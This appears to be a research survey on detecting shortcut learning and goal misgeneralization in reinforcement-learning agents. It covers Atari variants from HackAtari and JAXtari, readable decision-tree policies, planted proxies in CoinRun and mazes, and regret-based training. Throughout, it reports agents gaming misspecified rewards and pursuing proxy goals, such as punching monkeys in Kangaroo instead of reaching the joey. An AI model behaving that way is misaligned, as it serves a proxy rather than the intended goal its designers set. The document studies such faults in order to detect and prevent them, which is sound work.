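Moving 4 pixels to the right on the bottom floor therefore earns 4, and climbing 5 pixels earns 1. The agent loses the same amount if it walks back, so it can't collect the bonus by pacing back and forth. It also earns nothing by standing still near the joey, which avoids the flaw in the learned reward for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent could collect reward by standing still. However, the bonus is tied to this layout and would mislead an agent if the ladders were on the other side.

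The "guided" SCoBots in this table trained with the bonus. The third column uses the same scale as for Pong, with random play at 0 and the human reference player at 100.

| Player | Score | Rescaled | Completes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots without guidance | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 91 | no |
| Guided SCoBots | 4,050 ± 218 | 134 | yes |
| Deep agents | 790 ± 281 | 25 | no |
| Human reference | 3,035 | 100 | – |
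| Random play | 52 | 0 | – |

The guided SCoBots completed the level 100% of the time, so the repair worked. They also scored almost 50% more than the unguided ones, which doesn't fit well with the explanation for the fault, that punching earned more points than climbing. If that were true, the guided agents should have given up points to reach the joey.

The unguided agents may just have been poor at punching, and a highly skilled fighter might outscore the climbers. Deep agents trained on an older version of the environment averaged 13,297, so much higher scores are possible, but it isn't clear from the scores whether those agents punched or climbed.

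Another possibility is that climbing yields a high enough return but agents rarely discover it. An untrained agent meets monkeys on the bottom floor long before it first reaches the joey, and it may settle for the points it can already get. The fault would then lie in exploration during training rather than in what the reward favours. The bonus would fix this too, because it rewards every step along the way. Researchers could decide between the explanations by comparing the best return achievable by punching with the best achievable by climbing, over episodes of the same length.

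The repair changed more than the reward. For the guided agents, Delfosse and colleagues also pruned several concepts and limited how many nearby objects the agents received. They removed ten actions, including all eight that combine a punch with a direction, so the agents could punch only with the plain punch action. This may have made fighting less attractive, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

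Reading the policy mattered less for this fault than for the other two. Level completion is easy to record, and a few minutes of watching would reveal an agent that never leaves the bottom floor. A readable policy could be more useful for finding out why the agent stays there, but a single printed path isn't enough to establish the reason.

### Extracting rules automatically

Some of the search for faults can be automated. *LEGIBLE*, the method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), mines a trained policy for rules describing which actions the agent chooses or avoids in a given situation. It generalizes these rules using domain knowledge, evaluates which of the general rules are useful, and makes the agent follow those. The resulting policy improves on the original.

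Such an improvement is evidence of a fault, because imposing a rule changes nothing if the agent already follows it everywhere. It suggests that the agent learned something sensible but applied it inconsistently. A shortcut that the agent applied consistently would be harder to catch this way. For example, the rules mined from the Pong agent could include "move up when the opponent's paddle is higher", and following that rule more strictly might even raise the score in the ordinary game. Someone would still have to recognize that the rule is wrong, or test it in a game where the opponent stands still.

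*ReShap* (2026) fits decision trees and two kinds of regression model to agents trained with PPO, DQN and A2C. Its tests include the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner. One of its measures is the readable policy's return as a percentage of the original agent's return. This shows how much performance the conversion loses, but a high percentage is no evidence that the original agent plays for the right reasons, because a readable policy that copied a shortcut perfectly would also score 100%.

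### How many policies were read

The three faults in Pong, Kangaroo and DistShift come from two papers, each of which trained agents on nine tasks. In the table, a task has a policy in print if the paper shows a tree or at least one path through a tree.

| Paper | Tasks | Tasks with a policy in print | Faults linked to reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | 9 | 5 | 2 (Pong, Kangaroo) |
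| Marton and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 1 (DistShift) |

The total is three faults in eighteen tasks, or three in eight counting only the printed policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes DistShift again but adds no new test, so it doesn't change the total.

Neither fraction is a usable estimate of how often reading a policy reveals a fault. Both papers introduce a method for making readable policies, and finding a fault is the best way to show that the method is useful. A tree in which a reader found nothing odd is much less likely to appear in a figure. There is also no record of how many trees people read, or of how many rules looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless. Marton and colleagues trained five trees per task for their main comparison but discuss only a few individual trees.

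These gaps probably make reading policies look more productive than it is. There could easily be more than three faults in the agents themselves, because readers can miss them. Tennis is a possible example. The guided SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues scored 0.0 there, with a spread of 0.0. Two players who were winning points off each other would be unlikely to finish level every time. More likely, nobody was scoring, perhaps because the agent never served. Since the human reference score in Tennis is −8.3, a score of zero counts as better than human, and the paper lists Tennis among the games in which SCoBots outperform deep agents. If these agents were stalling, nobody noticed it by reading their policies.

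These two papers are also a small part of the field. Delfosse and colleagues cite about a dozen other works on transparent policies, most of which use trees, logic rules or programs, and some may contain further discoveries. A proper count would have to include all of these works, as well as the policies in which nobody found anything.

Readers of the DistShift and Kangaroo policies had something obvious to check for, because the DistShift task was a known trap and Kangaroo's documentation states the game's aim. Pong is the only game where reading the policy revealed a cue that nobody had already named. It is therefore the only clear example of the kind of discovery that checking for unknown faults would routinely require.

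## Testing agents on modified versions of their games

Pong with a motionless opponent and DistShift with a moved goal are examples of a general method. Researchers train an agent on the ordinary game, change one known feature, and let the agent play the modified version without further training. If its score collapses, its success depended in some way on what they changed. The method doesn't require inspecting the policy's internals, so it works on both unreadable networks and decision trees.

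For years, researchers have tested agents on altered Atari games. Blüml and colleagues cite two studies from 2018. In one, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents did badly on harder versions of their training games. In the other, Zhang, Wu and Pineau tested trained agents after abruptly changing the background. Two newer toolkits, HackAtari and JAXtari, offer hundreds of specific changes, so an experimenter can often find one that helps test a particular suspicion about an agent.

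### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so experimenters can't edit the rules directly. HackAtari instead changes the emulated console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. Delfosse and colleagues explain in *HackAtari* that memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, so writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into each makes the cars drive level with one another.

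An edit works only if it changes a cell that the game reads. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites the value at the next step. HackAtari can make its edits at every step or once at the start of an episode, and it can also replace the reward. It began in 2024 with 50 variants of 16 games and had more than 224 variants of over 33 games by the 2025 study.

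This method can only change what the game keeps in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are fixed in the program.

### Rewriting the game

JAXtari, the newer of the two toolkits, removes this restriction. Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics processors, so experimenters can edit the rules of each game as ordinary code. Some modifications replace a rule or constant before the game starts, and others adjust the game's state after each step.

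With JAXtari, an experimenter can mirror the ladders in Kangaroo, add a fourth one, or replace the coconuts with larger fireballs. The experimenter can also change how the game works, for instance by turning a bonus into a penalty. Delfosse and colleagues also list changes to the reward among JAXtari's advantages, but HackAtari already allowed those.

JAXtari is also fast enough to train a PPO agent from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to repeat a test with many agents and variants.

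The drawback of JAXtari is that its games are copies of the originals. To check the copies, Delfosse and colleagues had language-model agents write specifications from the manuals and compare them with the new code. People then played the original and the copy side by side. PPO agents learn at similar rates in both, and they find the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist. But small differences in timing and randomness remain, and a policy trained on one version doesn't transfer directly to the other. Anyone who wants to test an existing Atari agent with JAXtari therefore has to train a new one, which may not learn the same rule.

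### Performance Change

Both research teams measure the effect of a variant with the same formula, called *Performance Change* (PC):

PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and mod and org mark the modified and original games. A PC of 0% means the agent's lead over random play hasn't changed. At −100%, the agent does no better than random play in the modified game, and at +100%, its lead has doubled.

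In the Freeway variant StoppedCars, all the cars stand still. Blüml and colleagues report that a PPO agent's score fell from 31 crossings to 7.56, while random play rose from 0 to 0.53. This gives

PC = [(7.56 − 0.53) − (31 − 0)] / 31 = −23.97 / 31 ≈ −0.77,

a loss of 77%. People went from 17.74 crossings to 35.83, a gain of 99%.

An agent can score higher on a modified game than on the original and still do worse than random play. In a version of Bowling with only the top two pins, the PPO agent's score rose from 67 to 80, but random play scores 90 there.

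Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for everything, though. In Asterix, the player collects objects for points, and one variant swaps the character for Obelix. Random play then scores about 2,063 instead of 219, presumably because each object is worth more. The PPO agent's score dropped from 8,588 to 5,594, for a PC of −58%. But the agent scored 39 times as much as random play in the original game and less than three times as much in the variant, so −58% probably understates how much worse it played.

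### Why easier games are more telling

A drop in score is difficult to interpret when the modified game is harder. In one HackAtari variant of Boxing, the player can punch with only one arm. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents' scores fell from 91 to 2, but people's scores also fell, from about 1 to −13. The agents may have learned a sensible way to box with two arms rather than a shortcut.

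This is why Blüml and colleagues prefer simplifications, the variants on which people do as well as before or better. In StoppedCars, for example, the chicken no longer has to dodge moving traffic, so an agent that can cross a busy road should be able to cross this one. Yet DQN, C51 and i-DQN, which had scored between 27 and 33, all fell to 0, a drop that added difficulty can't explain.

The NoDanger variant of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and coconuts, which leaves a safe climb to the joey. People improved from 460 points in the ordinary game to 2,431 in the variant. The six kinds of deep agent scored between about 6,000 and 14,000 in the ordinary game, but none reached 100 in the variant.

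This result looks even more damning than the one from Freeway, but it is harder to interpret, because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. A useful control is an agent trained on the variant itself. Delfosse and colleagues included such agents in *HackAtari*, along with a small human study of at least three people per game:

| Variant | PPO, ordinary game | Same PPO agent, variant | PPO trained on variant | People, ordinary → variant |
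|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm | 91 | 2 | 82 | 1 → −13 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31 | 25 | 33 | 22 → 29 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |
| Kangaroo, NoDanger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, a PPO agent trained on the new maze scored nearly as much as one trained and tested on the old maze. PPO can therefore learn to score well on the new maze, so the original agent's drop to 456 must come from what it had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO agents scored 0 even when trained on the variant. People could earn points on these variants, but PPO didn't find the reward in 10 million steps.

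The original Kangaroo agents evidently hadn't learned to climb to the joey without monkeys around. This doesn't show that they used the monkeys as a proxy cue for the joey, because they may have been pursuing exactly the points they were rewarded for. Delfosse and colleagues also report that fighting monkeys scores 4.5 times as much as the goal in the game's manual. This supports the view that the problem in Kangaroo is a misspecified reward, although the figure seems to compare what agents learned to do rather than the best possible return from each strategy.

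Seaquest has a similar problem. Without enemies to shoot, a player scores only by rescuing six divers, and PPO agents trained on that version failed to learn to do so.

### The 2025 tests

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and one to four variants of each. They list 32 variants, though in one place they give the number as 30. The deep agents used DQN, MDQN, i-DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA. C51 was available for only 12 games. The object-centric agents included SCoBots and several networks that took object masks or lists of objects as input. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version.

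Every kind of agent did worse overall on the variants. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents and stayed above the human reference score on average, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variants that the researchers also gave to people. It kept most of its score, or raised it, on the variants of Asterix, Freeway, Pong, Space Invaders and StarGunner.

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did worse on them, so ten out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games. The ten also include the losses in Kangaroo and Seaquest, where the variants removed the agents' main source of points.

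The tree-based SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 variants. Part of this advantage comes from their object-centric input, which stays the same when the ball changes colour. But they and the other object-centric agents still lost a lot of performance on most variants that changed how the game works.

#### How people did

The simplification argument holds only if the variants are easier than the original games, or at least no harder. To test this, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and assigned each of them one game. The players practised the ordinary version for 10 to 15 minutes, played a scored 15-minute session of it, and then played the variant for 15 minutes. They received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for high scores. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after exclusions, although the paper also gives the number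 as 134.

People improved on 13 of the 15 variants. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars but also raises the reward for some robberies. In Ms. Pac-Man, their performance fell by about 37% by the PC formula when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that these players were tired or had memorized a safe route through the first maze. If the second explanation is right, people had also learned a shortcut. Either way, the new maze doesn't meet the definition of a simplification, at least for these players.

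The direction of the human gains is more informative than their size. A beginner who makes 18 crossings in Freeway has room to double that, while an agent that makes 33 does not. As with Pong, playing the variant last may also have helped the human players. They may have known what to expect too, since the sample information page for Freeway states that all cars are stopped, a warning the agents did not have.

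### JAXtari's results

The JAXtari study covers a wider mix of changes. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 games, with three random seeds and 10 million steps per run, and tested them on the modifications already available for each game. Most of the PC values were negative. In several games, simplifying the game or using new images for the same objects made agents that learned from pixels fail.

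Seven of the 15 games, including Freeway, Kangaroo and Pong, also appear in the 2025 study. The new results therefore partly confirm the old ones with newly trained agents and rebuilt games, though the research teams overlap.

Delfosse and colleagues also average the absolute size of the score changes, and they take the high average as a sign that scores consistently collapse. The average can't show this on its own, because large gains would raise it as much as large drops, and random variation between runs can only raise it. The signed changes are better evidence because they distinguish gains from drops.

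The training setup may have contributed to the drops. Blüml and colleagues tested agents in games that sometimes repeat the previous action at random, which makes it harder to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. The JAXtari agents trained without these random repeats.

A single average is also hard to interpret when the changes are varied. JAXtari's library contains new colours and easier layouts, but also versions of Beam Rider with only one life and of Phoenix with a penalty for shooting. Delfosse and colleagues recommend separating changes to appearance, dynamics and reward, and simplifications from harder variants. They label each modification with its type and expected effect so that others can do this.

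### What a drop leaves open

A reliable drop establishes that the agent's performance depends on whatever the experimenters changed. It doesn't reveal which rule the agent follows, as a second Freeway variant illustrates. Its name, "stop all cars edge", suggests that the cars stand at the edge of the screen. These are the scores that Blüml and colleagues report for both variants:

| Agent | Ordinary Freeway | StoppedCars | Cars stopped at edge |
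|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

If the researchers had run only StoppedCars, IMPALA would have looked sound and MDQN broken, and they would have concluded the opposite from the other variant alone.

MDQN, C51 and PPO may have learned to wait whenever a car is close. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, because the car soon drives on. An agent that learned this would wait forever next to a parked car and cross freely with the cars out of the way. That would be a failure to handle a new situation rather than a wrong goal. This explanation is a guess and doesn't fit IMPALA, DQN or i-DQN. Nobody has published a readable version of these policies that would suggest a better explanation.

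#### Unfamiliar input

Sometimes the change makes the intended cue itself hard to recognize. In a Breakout variant that recolours the paddle and ball, the PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4, but it did not fall when only the blocks changed colour. The agent seems to have recognized the ball by its brightness, which could be called a shortcut, but it may still have been steering by the ball, as its designers wanted, until it could no longer find it.

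The results from agents with binary masks support this reading. Their input shows where the objects are but not their colours, and they scored 259 in the ordinary game and 256 in the variant. Relying on colour is a different fault from following the wrong object, and it probably needs a different repair.

An agent that receives exact positions can still fail because of how its input describes them. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two agents with the same network design on 13 Atari games. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received positions relative to an important object, usually the player's character. On HackAtari variants, the first lost 30% of its score and the second lost 4%. The researchers measured performance from the lowest possible score rather than from the score of random play,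 so these percentages aren't directly comparable with PC.

Derstroff and colleagues point out that in Asterix, if a cauldron is 5 pixels to the right of the player, the correct move is the same anywhere on the screen. But an agent that receives screen positions gets different numbers at each place, so it has to learn the move again for each one. When a variant shifts the scene, the agent may fail because it never learned the move in the new places, rather than because it relied on an irrelevant object. The SCoBots' concepts include distances between objects, which may explain some of their robustness.

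#### The reply from human performance

Blüml and colleagues argue that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the agents' failures, because the variants were also new to people, who coped with them. When an agent fails where people easily adapt, the researchers conclude that it hadn't learned to choose its actions for the right reasons.

This is convincing evidence that the variants are not too hard. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they are unfamiliar, because people start with knowledge that the agents never had a chance to learn, such as that a ball of another colour is still a ball and that a parked car won't run anyone over. An agent could have a sound rule for the ordinary game and still lack that knowledge.

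Blüml and colleagues also argue that if an agent trained only on the original game can solve enough different variants, it probably pursues the intended goal. This seems right, because a shortcut is unlikely to keep working across many unrelated changes. Solving a single variant is much weaker evidence. A Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle, for example, could solve every variant that leaves the opponent's behaviour unchanged.

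They acknowledge that developers might tune agents to the published variants, which would make even a long series of passes weaker evidence. They add that there is no common scale of difficulty for comparing performance drops across variants, and that results from Atari may not carry over to more realistic settings.

#### How much a predicted collapse adds

Collapses are so common that correctly predicting one is only weak evidence for a suspected shortcut. According to the published scores, PPO lost more than half its performance on about 20 of the 32 variants, or 62%. Suppose a shortcut would certainly make the agent collapse in a certain variant, but agents without the shortcut would also collapse there 62% of the time. Observing the collapse then multiplies the odds in favour of the shortcut by only 1/0.62, or about 1.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 62%.

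This calculation is rough because the 32 variants aren't a random sample and some of the 20 collapses may come from the suspected kind of shortcut. But it shows why the score alone is weak evidence about a specific rule. The collapse on LazyEnemy is stronger evidence than a typical one because that variant leaves the ball's path to the agent unchanged.

### Building a variant around a named cue

To find out whether an agent follows a particular proxy cue, an experimenter needs a variant that meets four conditions:

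- The proxy and intended cues call for different actions in many of the states that the agent will reach. In training, such states were rare or absent.
- The intended cue still works. An experimenter can check this with a short hand-written policy that uses only the intended cue and should score about as well as before. This is a better control than human players, because it brings no outside knowledge.
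- Each cue keeps to values that the agent met in training, even though the combination is new.
- The proxy rule predicts a specific behaviour, which a merely confused agent would be unlikely to show.

The recoloured Breakout game fails the first condition because no second cue conflicts with the ball's position. NoDanger also fails it because it removes the monkeys instead of making them a misleading cue. These variants can show that an agent is fragile, but not that it follows a specific proxy.

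A policy that someone has already read makes such a variant much easier to design, because it names the cue and gives the action that should follow. Here is an invented example from Kangaroo. The route to the joey leads right on the bottom floor, left on the next, and so on. Suppose that a decision tree chooses its direction by testing the number of the floor and never tests where the ladder is. In the ordinary game, this works as well as looking for the ladder. JAXtari has a variant that mirrors all the ladders, which separates the two rules:

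| Agent on the bottom floor | Ordinary ladders | Mirrored ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Goes towards the ladder | right, then climbs | climbs close to the start |
| Goes by the floor number | right, then climbs | right, and stays at the far end |
| Confused by any new layout | right, then climbs | no predictable pattern |

The kangaroo starts at the bottom left, so mirroring the ladders puts the first one nearby and shortens the route to the joey. The reward stays the same, and the agent already encounters a ladder on the left on every second floor. If the agent walks to the right-hand end and stays there in episode after episode, the floor rule explains this much better than general confusion does, whereas a low score alone would fit either explanation.

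HackAtari couldn't run this test because it can't move the ladders. JAXtari can move them, but it offers 25 ready-made changes to Kangaroo, and an experimenter without a tree would have little reason to start with this one and little idea what to watch for.

The tree also predicts which changes should not make the agent fail. If the tree never tests the colour of the monkeys, recolouring them should leave the agent's moves unchanged. This follows directly if the agent acts by the tree, but it needs testing if the agent is a network that the tree imitates. If recolouring made the network play much worse, the tree would have missed something the network uses.

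## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Correctly predicting one agent's collapse from its tree is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often reading trees works. To measure that, researchers need a set of agents whose faults they already know, so they can count how many faulty agents a method flags (hits), how many it passes (misses) and how many sound agents it flags (false alarms). They can't get these counts from ordinary Pong agents, because nobody knows for certain which of those are sound.

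The usual solution is to plant the shortcut. Experimenters choose a proxy cue, build training levels in which it always coincides with the intended cue, and then test the agent in levels where the two cues no longer coincide. The test is necessary because an agent may not learn the planted proxy. Because they chose the proxy, experimenters know what to look for, and they can train agents that don't rely on it for comparison by separating the two cues during training.

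### The coin, the cheese and the keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments in 2021. They modified games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games that generate new levels automatically, and used PPO to train deep agents on 100,000 levels. With so many levels, an agent has to learn skills that work in new levels rather than memorize a sequence of moves, and it could then use those skills to pursue the wrong goal.

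| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze, position | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, appearance | one yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

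In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin. It wasn't completely indifferent, though. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real agent missed it less often.

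Even when researchers plant a shortcut, it can be unclear which rule the agent learned. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end of the level. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it in 114 episodes and went through it every time, so "move right" is the better description. But the *critic*, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing the coin made no significant difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

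In the keys and chests game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory, which looks more like a wrong goal than general confusion.

More varied training helped, but the amount needed differed between games. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until that area was quite large.

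They also checked their own test for goal-directed behaviour on cases with known answers. In a 20-by-20 grid, they generated paths that headed for the correct goal, headed for the goal's old position, or wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The test gave the first two kinds a probability above 0.999 of coming from a goal-directed agent, and the wandering paths a probability of 0.07. It therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a loss of competence. But the test requires data on the agent's behaviour in the changed environment, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger.

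### Colour, shape and the luck of the run

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the gem experiment, which had suggested that agents prefer colour to shape. Shrinking the screen for the agent made the red line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time, so agents may sometimes have chosen the gem because they couldn't see the line.

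The researchers built a simpler five-by-five maze in which both objects stayed visible at the agent's resolution. This cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. For the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels.

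Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, but others still chose the gem. Someone who had trained only one agent and tested it with a green line could easily have reported a preference for shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the network receives colour. A screen image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

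| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can find the training goal through either the red or the green colour channel. If it relies on the green channel, it can't see the red line and goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for yellow. When the choice is between a green line and the gem, the same agent sees both and may choose the line, so neither "colour" nor "shape" describes its rule well.

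To test the idea, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of that variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek couldn't explain why agents trained to find a red line, which is visible in only one channel, also split when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem.

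Some agents were stranger. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, someone who inspected 100 runs would have only an 18% chance of seeing one:

1 − (511/512)^100 ≈ 0.18.

An inspection therefore covers only the trained policy that the inspector read. Retraining with the same code and settings can produce a policy that scores equally well using a different rule, so the new policy needs its own inspection. This also applies to the printed trees for Pong and DistShift.

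### How little pressure rare levels exert

A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the agent's reward. As before, α is the share of such levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, so perfect pursuit of the proxy lowers average return by at most α. The training settings of Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate how weak the training pressure against the proxy can be.

The agent trained on 256 mazes in parallel and updated its policy after every 128 steps in each. A run of 200 million steps therefore has about 6,100 updates. If each update uses 256 new levels, the agent sees about 1.56 million levels during the run.

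| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Average number per update | Updates with at least one | Largest loss in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 2.5% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 26 | nearly all | 0.1 |

Suppose returns vary between levels with a standard deviation of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure. The average over 256 levels then varies by about 0.3/√256 ≈ 0.019 by chance. At α = 0.01%, that variation is almost 190 times the loss from pursuing the proxy. Even an average over the whole run would vary by about 0.00024, still more than the loss. The loss clearly stands out within a single update only at α = 10%.

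PPO does better than these averages suggest, because it learns from the outcomes of particular moves. A network that recognizes the unusual levels can improve on those levels specifically, but it would have to learn to do so from about 156 unusual levels among 1.56 million.

### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose giving distinguishing levels more weight by training on *regret*, which is the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ, it is

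G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return. Standard training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels that make it largest.

The two objectives can rank agents in opposite orders. In this invented example, one level in 10,000 is distinguishing and the best possible return is always 1:

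| Agent | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, slightly clumsily | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Standard training favours the agent with the wrong goal, and minimax regret favours the clumsy one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum loses at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. A policy that sees the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level. The guarantee requires that the adversary has access to all the relevant levels and that the reward is correct in them.

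An adversary that selects levels for low returns works less well because it chooses impossible levels. When the researchers tried this, about 80% of the levels it kept had cheese that the agent couldn't reach, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Selecting for regret avoids this problem because the best achievable return on an impossible level is zero, so the regret is also zero.

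Regret depends on the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, so practical methods use estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared one such estimate, based on the best return the agent had achieved in a level, with the exact value, which they could compute because their mazes were small.

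#### Results in the grid worlds

They built three grid worlds modelled on the earlier experiments: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied α from 0.001% to 10% and compared three ways of choosing levels. *Domain randomization*, the standard method, draws levels from the fixed mix. *PLR⊥* stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. *ACCEL* also edits the stored levels to make similar ones.

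With domain randomization, the agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner and keys games, or about 1% in the dish game. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game, and ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested. Extra training did not close the gap in the dish game, where 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization still worked less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

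Estimated regret was less reliable. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the estimate did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the best return it has achieved there can be far below what is possible. The estimated regret is then too low, and the most informative levels look unimportant.

None of the methods could replay distinguishing levels that never appeared. With α = 0, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. An adversary confined to ordinary Pong would have the same problem unless its designers let it change the opponent's behaviour.

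Robust training doesn't remove the need for testing either. The researchers placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and found that some policies failed at certain positions while succeeding at others. A test with only a few positions could miss these failures.

### What agents learned earlier

Training history also affects which goal an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

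The agents' preferences were surprisingly consistent, given that training had never rewarded them for choosing between the objects in these pairs. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Goals learned early often persisted. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. Agents also learned less about the new goal if it shared a feature with the old one. For example, agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross.

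Brown and Young's model offers an explanation. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a target. Here is a simplified version with a target of 1, in which all features are equally easy to learn:

| Feature | Before training | After training on a red diamond | After training on a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
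| Red | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

When training on the red cross begins, "red" already supplies half the target, so training splits only the other half between "red" and "cross". An agent trained only on the red cross would value "cross" at 0.5. The agent in the table would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its latest task was to find a cross.

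In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The model predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 79% of clear cases, and it fitted agents left out of the fitting almost as well as those included. A version that used only the latest goal did much worse, but ignoring the order of the goals made little difference.

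Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so a surprising difference between two particular agents might come from the random seed. Their averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Which cues to suspect

These experiments suggest some shortcuts to look for when inspecting a policy. Agents often relied on a position that never changed in training, or on an intermediate step that occurred more often than the reward, such as collecting a key. They also favoured cues prominent in their input. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they encoded both once, even agents trained with domain randomization were fairly robust at low values of α.

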